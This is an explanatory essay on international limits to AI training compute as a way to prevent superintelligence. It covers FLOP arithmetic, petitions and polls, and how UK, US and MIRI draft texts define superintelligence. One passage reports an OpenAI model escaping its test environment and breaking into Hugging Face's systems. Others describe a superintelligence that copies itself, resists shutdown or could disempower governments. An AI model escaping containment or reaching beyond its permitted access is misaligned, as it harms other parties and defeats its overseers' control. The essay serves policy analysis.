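# Limiting AI Training Compute Internationally Only to Prevent Superintelligence

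## Training compute, superintelligence and international limits

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training an AI model. An international compute limit would be an agreement among states to forbid training runs above a stated amount. Some campaigners, researchers and legislators want states to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, while leaving today's AI legal. A compute limit seems suited to this goal because AI has improved alongside a steep rise in the compute used to train each new model. The rest of the progress comes from better methods, which Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, calls "know-how". Almost no one outside AI companies has a clear idea of how much progress comes from compute and how much from know-how, and a compute limit would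 directly restrict only compute.

### How developers train a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Their values come from a two-stage training process rather than from a programmer's choices.

In pretraining, the developer feeds the network text split into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). At each point, the network assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A program compares these predictions with the real text and slightly adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that would have improved the predictions. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts unseen text well. Developers track its progress using the pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts.

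After pretraining, a network can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into a product by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever led to high scores. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits this stage with the ability to solve science problems and write code, among other things, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The gain can be large. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o 127 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. A compute limit that counted only pretraining would miss whatever produced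 that gap.

Inference is the use of the finished model. Every answer to a user takes some computation, and more if the model reasons at length before answering, but the model's parameters do not change. A limit on training compute does not restrict inference.

### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed.) For a language model there is a handy approximation:

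training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. In models that use only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count.

For example, Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38 followed by 24 zeros. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps the main public database of such figures, lists the same number.

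Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A cluster of 16,000 H100s running at 40% of rated speed would take about 70 days to complete a run the size of Llama's.

Many developers publish neither set of facts. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores, which is less accurate. When its researchers tried this on models of known size, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for one model. Epoch AI labels its records by their likely error, and those in the least certain class may be off by a factor of 30 in either direction.

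Even a developer with perfect records would need rules for what to count. Companies run many experiments before a big training run to find out which recipe works. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Anthropic researcher who considers these experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. The operations they use don't belong to any single model. The rules would also have to address numerical precision, because chips commonly work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same number of weeks can perform quite different numbers of operations. These problems don't rule out a limit, but negotiators would have to settle them in the text.

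### The largest training runs so far

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares Grok 4 with some earlier models, using Epoch AI's estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

| Model | Developer and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 |
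| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7 |
| Grok 3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 24 |

*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that half of notable models have no estimate of their training compute, including almost every leading model of the past year. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace had continued from Grok 4, someone would be training a model with around 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone is.

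The limited evidence from inside the companies suggests the opposite. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases much less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, a forum member replying in the same thread, noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He guessed that the large run the company has postponed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Still, 5 × 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable lower bound for the largest run to date.

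Training compute is a poor guide to which model is best. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, but Transformer reported that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, which many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI), performs about as well as capable humans across most cognitive tasks, such as writing a contract, planning an experiment or learning an unfamiliar job. Superintelligence is far more capable. Both terms imply breadth, so a chess program that no human can beat is neither, because it can't do anything else. Bills and draft treaties define superintelligence in several other ways, some of them much wider.

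In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, so it might do a year of thinking in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that they far outperform any existing mind or institution. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as a human is smarter than a chimpanzee, a gap that speeding up the chimpanzee would not close.

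The three forms use compute differently, which matters for a compute limit. Quality depends mostly on how the developer trained the model, while speed and numbers can also come from inference. Producing one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B. The cluster of 16,000 H100s described above, running at a tenth of its rated speed, could therefore produce about 2 million tokens a second, roughly as much as half a million people talking at once. Llama 3.1 is not human-level, and running many copies would not make it so, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that is. A limit on training compute would not restrict how many copies of that model its owner runs, or how fast.

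### Why regulators reach for compute

A regulator worried about a dangerous capability would prefer to measure it directly, but testing requires a model, and a finished model may already have the capability the regulator wants to prevent. Training compute can be assessed earlier. The developer has to reserve chips and plan the length of the run in advance, so both the developer and the regulator can calculate the total before training starts and track compute use during the run.

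Hardware is also far easier to control than software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost and send across a border in seconds. Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, but easy to quantify and audit. The essay adds that chips, unlike uranium, can have built-in controls that make them confirm their location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a licensed number of operations until the user gets new permission.

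The chips are concentrated as well. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Five American companies held around 71% of the global total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The biggest data centres are also hard to hide. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion.

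It is easier to hide what such a site does than to hide the site itself. At 40% of rated speed, a site of that size could complete a run as large as Grok 4's in about three weeks. Smaller runs would take less time. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could already do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, while the original run took OpenAI 90 to 100 days. Inspectors would therefore need to know what each chip is doing from week to week, even if they knew where every chip was.

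California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify the frontier models whose developers owe special safety duties, but neither law limits the size of a training run. McCandlish's disclosure indicates that most of a leading company's 2026 models fall below this threshold, which is a problem for both laws. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan now considers total training compute a much worse indicator of a model's ability than pretraining loss, because methods have improved so fast. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would cover more of its own models, and this weakens the suspicion that it is downplaying compute to avoid regulation.

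### What an international limit consists of

The fullest draft agreement for limiting training compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs above a lower threshold would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

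A limit on training compute requires a reporting duty, under which owners declare their chips and developers declare the larger runs they plan. These declarations must be verified, because rival governments will not trust each other's reports. Scher and colleagues propose that states locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor their use, starting with whether a given set of chips is training a model or only running one. For finding undeclared chips, they list intelligence gathering, monitoring of electricity consumption, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Enforcement starts with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, escalates to sanctions, and ends with states disrupting a forbidden project if nothing else works.

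These limits have to be international because developers can move. Aguirre argues that a company can usually get around any local prohibition by changing location. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that a deal between those two countries without worldwide enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

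Their agreement, however, covers much more than superintelligence. It also restricts research into better training methods and aims to halt progress before anyone builds human-level AI that could automate AI research. Aguirre comes closer to what many campaigners want by distinguishing developments that states must prohibit, primarily a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general systems that they must manage. Aguirre asks for definitions of the prohibited developments that are "as crisp as possible". A number of FLOP is about as crisp as a definition gets, but it measures the size of a calculation rather than a system's ability, so it is unclear whether a compute limit could target superintelligence alone.

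## The call to forbid only superintelligence, and the reasons for it

The best-known call to ban only superintelligence is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Aguirre co-founded. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

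The sentence contains no compute number, enforcement body or definition of superintelligence. It also leaves open who would judge whether scientists agree and how to measure buy-in. The only description of superintelligence is in a note above the sentence: AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a reissue of the launch press release, sets a lower bar of outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system could meet that bar well before it met the definition in the note. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed, describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. On his reading, the burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it does in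 the approval of a new drug.

The signatories are a deliberately odd mixture. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern neural networks, and Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. So did Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the total was almost 65,000 by the end of October 2025. By June 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatories.

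In March 2023 the same institute had asked for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. That May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, places the 2025 statement between these two. It demands more than a statement of priorities, but it doesn't ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

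### The polling

The institute published a poll at the same time, for which the consulting firm Bryson Gillette had questioned 2,000 American adults in the preceding weeks. The margin of error was 2.2 points. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist. Those who said it should never exist made up 30% of the whole sample, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Only 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

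Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited that last figure to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because about 16% of respondents were content with either normal business development or the fastest possible development, and another 16% had no clear position. Many people also formed their opinions during the survey, in which respondents read a description of superhuman AI that included many researchers' view that it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Respondents read about enormous benefits too, and 67% said that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build it.

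Later polls had similar results, though. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely voters using wording very close to the Statement's, and 69% agreed while 9% were against (*New Poll*, 2026). Fox News, which has no stake in the campaign, asked a more general question and found that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful AI development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, though there was little agreement on who should regulate it (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

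### From petition to parliaments

ControlAI, a nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, has taken the demand to legislators in meetings. It began in Britain in late 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three staff working on the campaign full-time. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators supported the campaign, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. These figures come from lgonza's forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, whose authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. About half of the politicians ControlAI met who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

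The British lawmakers signed a statement that describes superintelligent systems as a threat to national and global security and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but not a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada goes further and calls on the country to negotiate an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". It has support from Liberals, Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois, but only thirteen people are listed, one of whom signed for all the Bloc's MPs. Miotti combines these two rather different requests when he writes of more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits "up to a ban".

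On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked in the House of Lords what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. In the debate that followed (Hansard, 2026), peers widely agreed about the danger but much less about the remedy. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, with Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, thought it unenforceable. Lord Patel said moratoriums don't work. Others, including the Bishop of Hereford, saw no safe alternative.

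Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not propose a moratorium. She said that existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use, that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and that nobody can be sure how AI will develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. She would not speculate about legislation. Regulation at the point of use is poorly suited to what Hunt was asking about. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had objected a few minutes earlier that rules about a system's use come too late if the system is beyond human control.

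By July, Luciana Berger was leading the campaign in the Lords, according to Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel has also introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

### Why stop at superintelligence

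Supporters give three reasons for forbidding only superintelligence. First, the danger comes from systems nobody can control, so people can keep the AI that already helps them. Second, a demand that leaves everything else alone will attract people who would refuse a broader one. Third, governments can agree to it without giving anything up, since no state gains from a system nobody can control.

Campaigners can cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a good example of useful AI that a prohibition on superintelligence would not affect. Tarassenko told the Lords that AlphaFold is already superhuman by the company's own scale, but only at that one task. The prohibition would also allow today's chatbots, which are general systems that people in many fields now rely on.

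The Statement does not forbid a general system about as able as a good scientist, though some of the people who signed would probably prefer that it did. Such a system is neither a specialised tool nor a superintelligence, but campaigners often talk as if those were the only choices. The press release calls for "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems", and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed, wants powerful tools for curing disease but no autonomous machines smarter than people.

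Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), he argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. A ban would give up those gains on the basis of predictions. This objection has limited force against the Statement as worded, because AI could improve a great deal and still fall short of superintelligence. It has much more force against a compute limit, because a regulator who doesn't know where superintelligence begins has to leave a safety margin, and everything useful inside that margin is lost.

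The evidence partly supports the claim about a wider coalition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the 2023 pause letter, by comparison, did lasting harm because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who raises the dangers of advanced AI. But Sriram Krishnan, another critic, called the 2025 Statement a "Stop AI" letter despite its narrow text.

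The public also doesn't seem to distinguish superintelligence from less advanced AI as sharply as the Statement does. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 64% said that superhuman AI should never exist or should wait until it is proven safe, and 57% said the same of expert-level AI, which is roughly human-level. An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe also had 64% support. If ordinary voters were the only audience, the campaigners would gain very little by limiting their demand to superintelligence. The narrower aim has to be justified by the support it wins from officials, scientists and business people.

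Support is also broad partly because the sentence leaves out details. Bannon and Rice did not have to agree on a FLOP limit or on who would inspect data centres. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main author of America's AI Action Plan, criticised this lack of detail within days of the launch. In Mowshowitz's account of the exchange, Ball argued that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign" because it would need a global body with enormous power. The safety condition bothered him most, because he could not see how existing research would continue if developers had to establish safety first. He said he would have kept quiet had the text simply been "we shouldn't do this ever".

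Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The writer Scott Alexander made the related point that a public declaration lets people discover how many others share their view, and that the detailed plans can follow. Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. He is right, and this matters more here than it did in the original argument. An inspector can establish a worker's age, but the campaigners against superintelligence, who have won support for the principle, still have to find something an inspector could check.

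### Whether any state would gain

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He makes the case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute. A nuclear weapon is an instrument, he writes, but superintelligent AI could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, so a state that built it would not be arming itself or anyone else.

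In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) proposes that the United States take the lead by banning superintelligence domestically and seeking a "trust but verify" agreement with other countries, backed by export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who develops it anyway. Like Aguirre, he thinks monitoring is feasible because the hardware is scarce. One firm in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and one Dutch firm makes the machines that print them. He also concedes that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years, so the treaty might work only for a limited time even if every country signed it.

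The argument from shared interest is sound if nobody could control a superintelligence. Suppose a government believes it would keep control with probability p. Building superintelligence first would then carry a p chance of an enormous advantage over every rival and a 1 − p chance of losing everything. Browne and Miotti put p at roughly zero, and at zero a government has no reason to build it. If p were 0.9, some governments would build it, especially if they expected a rival to do so otherwise.

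Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the Lords that serious people put the danger of superintelligence at around 10%, which he called significant. But he said he worried even more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first while the West restrained itself. Castro makes the same point about China, which he says will not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States does. Both arguments can hold even if superintelligence is dangerous, because they rest on the view that some builders are worse than others.

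The campaigners can partly answer Markham, who was attacking a one-sided moratorium, whereas Hunt was asking for an international agreement. Hunt also pointed out that states signed nuclear and chemical weapons treaties in times at least as tense as these. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admit that some governments might be reckless enough to proceed. They conclude that a treaty needs strict monitoring and enforcement. That is sensible, but it means accepting that self-interest alone would not sustain the agreement.

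The Statement would lift the prohibition once scientists agree that superintelligence is controllable, which creates a further difficulty. As research approached that point, every government's estimate of p would rise, and so would the reward for defecting early. The shared interest in the prohibition is therefore strongest while control looks hopeless. That interest also covers only superintelligence itself. A more capable AI just below the line is still a military and economic asset, so each state has reason to go as near to the line as it dares.

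### Whether a ban is premature

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has compared banning superintelligence with banning jet engines in 1920, before anyone had built one. Tarassenko told the Lords that LeCun thinks language is only a small part of intelligence, that today's language models will not lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence is a long way off. Castro (2025), in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, also considers the fears speculative and prefers auditing high-risk systems and monitoring incidents.

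Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford (and is not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan), wrote a longer reply to Miotti's essay in the same magazine, Persuasion. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that intelligence isn't a single measurable quantity, that self-improvement always runs into limits, and that computers have no goals beyond those people give them. These arguments are better than the subtitle, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Taken literally, the subtitle is wrong, because states can forbid a thing before anyone has made it, and sometimes that is the best time to do so.

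He illustrates limits with a web browser. A programmer can cut a page's loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth of a second, but can never make the page arrive before the user asks for it. The example correctly shows that a limit exists, but not where it lies for AI, and a limit far above human ability would not be reassuring.

On goals, Kaplan cites an incident from July 2026 in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks. Once out, the model finished its task and reported the results, which Kaplan takes as proof that it had no aims of its own. He may be right, but the Statement's condition is that superintelligence be controllable, and a system that breaks into another company to do better on a test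 fails that condition either way.

Kaplan's strongest argument is that a ban on superintelligence alone could not be enforced. He writes that no test separates current AI from superintelligence and no one can tell which research leads there, so an effective ban would have to stop all AI research and withdraw today's leading models. Someone could fully accept Miotti's warning and still agree with this argument. A compute limit would provide the missing test if someone could determine where to set it.

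Hunt had already responded to the objection that it was too early to act, using an example he credited to Baroness Harding. In the 1980s Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research proposed that no one should grow a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, when scientists could manage only two. The committee settled the moral question well before the technology arrived, and Britain's fertility research prospered under the rule.

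The 14-day limit on embryo research is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a law must wait until scientists can do what it forbids, but it is less help in designing the law. The committee had a biological reason for choosing 14 days, since soon afterwards the embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of a body plan. A limit in FLOP would be as easy to count as one in days, but nobody has found the event in AI development that it should precede.

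Mowshowitz instead argues that the loudest opponents of the Statement mostly think superintelligence is many years away, and that if they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime. This argument works for a rule that applies only to superintelligence itself, but not for a compute limit with a generous safety margin, which could stop useful training runs long before any dangerous one. LeCun's jet engine comparison also has a weakness, because the world's richest companies were not announcing plans to build jet engines in 1920, as they now are with superintelligence. Still, if he is right that language models are a dead end, a limit calibrated on them would be of little use against whatever comes next.

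### Critics who want a wider pause

PauseAI, a campaigning group, thinks forbidding only superintelligence is not enough. Its October 2024 proposal (PauseAI, 2024) would halt the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. This would cover any general system that has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The compute limit is stricter than "more powerful than GPT-4" suggests, because GPT-4 itself used about twice that much. Specialised systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt.

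PauseAI (2025) replaced the reference to GPT-4 with "the most powerful general AI systems", and in February 2026 the group demonstrated outside the European Parliament for a global treaty to pause frontier development. It argues that the problem of making AI pursue what its makers intend, known as alignment, may have no solution, and that a newly published algorithm could bring a sudden jump in ability. It also argues that training costs keep falling, so a few thousand dollars might one day be enough to train a superintelligence. Someone who believes all this will worry that a limit set only at superintelligence would come too late, because no one can tell where that threshold lies.

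The defenders of the narrow aim don't really dispute the danger. They defend the aim on tactical grounds. Mowshowitz thinks the 2023 letter asked for a pause too soon and damaged the cause's credibility for years. Soares, whose institute wants far stricter limits, signed the Statement although he would have worded it differently. ControlAI and PauseAI both endorsed a broader declaration on AI in March 2026. Their positions are also closer than their slogans suggest, because ControlAI's strategy, as lgonza and a co-author describe it, targets both superintelligence and "precursor technologies", the capabilities and research that bring it nearer.

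## How bills and draft treaties define superintelligence

Unlike a petition, a criminal law has to define superintelligence so that developers know what is forbidden. Three texts propose definitions. The first is the ControlAI bill that Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons in September 2026. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write it, and the group sees it as a first step towards an international agreement. The second is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress the same month. The third is a draft agreement, with its definition in Article II, that Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

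The table compares the three texts. The British column follows the draft that ControlAI published.

| | UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | An AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police | An AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | An AI system that can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
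| Basis of the definition | Harm | Performance or harm | Harm |
| What else it restricts | Precursor resources, skills and accelerants | Systems with any of six "precursor" traits | Training above set limits, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Role of compute | Suppliers report who uses it; no limit | Threshold for a temporary pause | Limit on training runs |
| State of mind | Intention or recklessness | Recklessness is enough | Unauthorised training above the limits counts as aiming at superintelligence |
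| Heaviest penalty | Life imprisonment | 20 years in prison | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Status | Private member's bill | Senate bill S. 5493, not passed | Proposal that no state has adopted |

### Performance, harm and proxies

A performance-based definition compares an AI system with people, so it must specify which people, which tasks, what share of those tasks, and by how much the system must outperform them. The note above the *Statement on Superintelligence* specifies all of this only roughly. Scher and colleagues use a similar description in their introduction, but Article II of their draft treaty relies on a different test.

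A definition by harm looks at what a system could do to people or institutions. Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is the purest example, since it never mentions human ability. The bill treats superintelligence as a threat to the state, as did one supporter of the ban who called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" in a speech that Pinsent Masons quotes. The definition is therefore wider than the usual meaning. A program that could only break into networks would qualify if it could paralyse the police and the army. The draft also lists four authorities joined by "and", so a court would have to decide whether a system that could defeat only one of them counts.

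MIRI's threshold is far higher than the UK bill's. A system that could bring down the British government but do nothing worse would be illegal under the UK bill but would not meet the definition in MIRI's Article II. The US bill's harm test is between the two. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counted "overthrowing or undermining" the US government as a way of disempowering humanity, and undermining a government takes much less than causing human extinction.

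A definition by proxy uses something that inspectors can measure and that tends to accompany the danger, such as training compute. Nuclear inspectors, for example, account for plutonium and treat 8 kilograms as a significant quantity, so they don't have to judge whether a weapon could end civilisation. However, a harmless system can exceed a proxy limit and a dangerous one can stay below it. None of the three texts defines superintelligence by proxy, but all of them rely on proxies to make their definitions enforceable.

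### "Match" and "exceed" in the American bill

The bill's 3 September summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A press release from the same day, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted at the time that the bill's full text was not yet out.

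When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, its definition apparently no longer included "match". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) both use "exceeds". *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, so "most" seems to have replaced "a broad range" as well.

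Suppose evaluators compare a system with skilled professionals at 100 kinds of work, and it equals them at 60, beats them at 30 and does worse at 10. This system is superintelligence under the September summary, because it matches or exceeds people at 90 kinds of work, but not under the later wording, because it exceeds them at only 30. With "match" in the definition, the bill would have banned human-level AI like this system, so anyone who wants to keep human-level AI legal needs that word left out.

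The later wording is still very different from the usual meaning of superintelligence. Neither the summary nor the press accounts of the bill give a margin by which a system must outperform humans. If the system in the example became very slightly better than the professionals at another 21 kinds of work, it would exceed them at 51 and become illegal, although users would notice little difference. Whether a system is illegal also depends on which humans it is compared with. AI models already outperform the average adult at many written tasks, but outperforming the best specialist in each field would be far harder.

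The summary also included any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. This is reasonable because post-training can add a great deal to a model's abilities, but it would make developers responsible for how others might modify their models later.

### Why a test of harm comes too late

The definitions refer to what a system could do, so a developer can break the law before anyone gets hurt. But they apply only once a system with the prohibited capability exists. Under a test based on potential harm, for example, a half-trained model is not superintelligence until it could overthrow a government. The UK definition shows the problem most clearly, because the forbidden system is one that can neutralise the police, who would have to seize it.

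It would also be hard to prove in court that a system could defeat the armed forces, because a prosecutor would need either a dangerous demonstration or expert witnesses who agree on a prediction. Performance tests are easier to use because evaluators can compare a system with people at harmless tasks and repeat the comparison during training, though they can't do this until there is a system to test.

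Ordinary law can work with vague definitions. Courts sometimes misjudge whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but society survives those mistakes. Vagueness can even make a law more effective. A company facing a precise limit can pay lawyers to help it get as close as possible, as multinationals do with tax, whereas a company facing an uncertain limit and long prison sentences may stay well clear of it. But American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and an honest developer couldn't know whether its next model was legal. A vague definition with severe penalties would probably deter careful companies most.

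### Resources, skills and accelerants in the UK bill

ControlAI's answer is to regulate what comes before superintelligence. The bill sorts these precursors into three groups and treats each differently.

Precursor resources are inputs that officials can measure. Compute is the only one the bill names, though ministers could add others. The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers, who would have to record who uses their chips, how much they use and, as far as they know, for what purpose. Any supplier who suspected a customer of committing an offence would have to report it. The bill sets no limit on compute. It defines compute as the capacity to perform operations, which depends on how many chips somebody has and how fast they run. A minister who wanted to limit training compute would need a different measure, the total number of operations in a training run.

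Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence. The bill requires ministers to list four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and other resources, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill independently, with human involvement that is nominal or too slight to amount to real control. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, including filtering training data and making sure reinforcement learning doesn't reward the skills.

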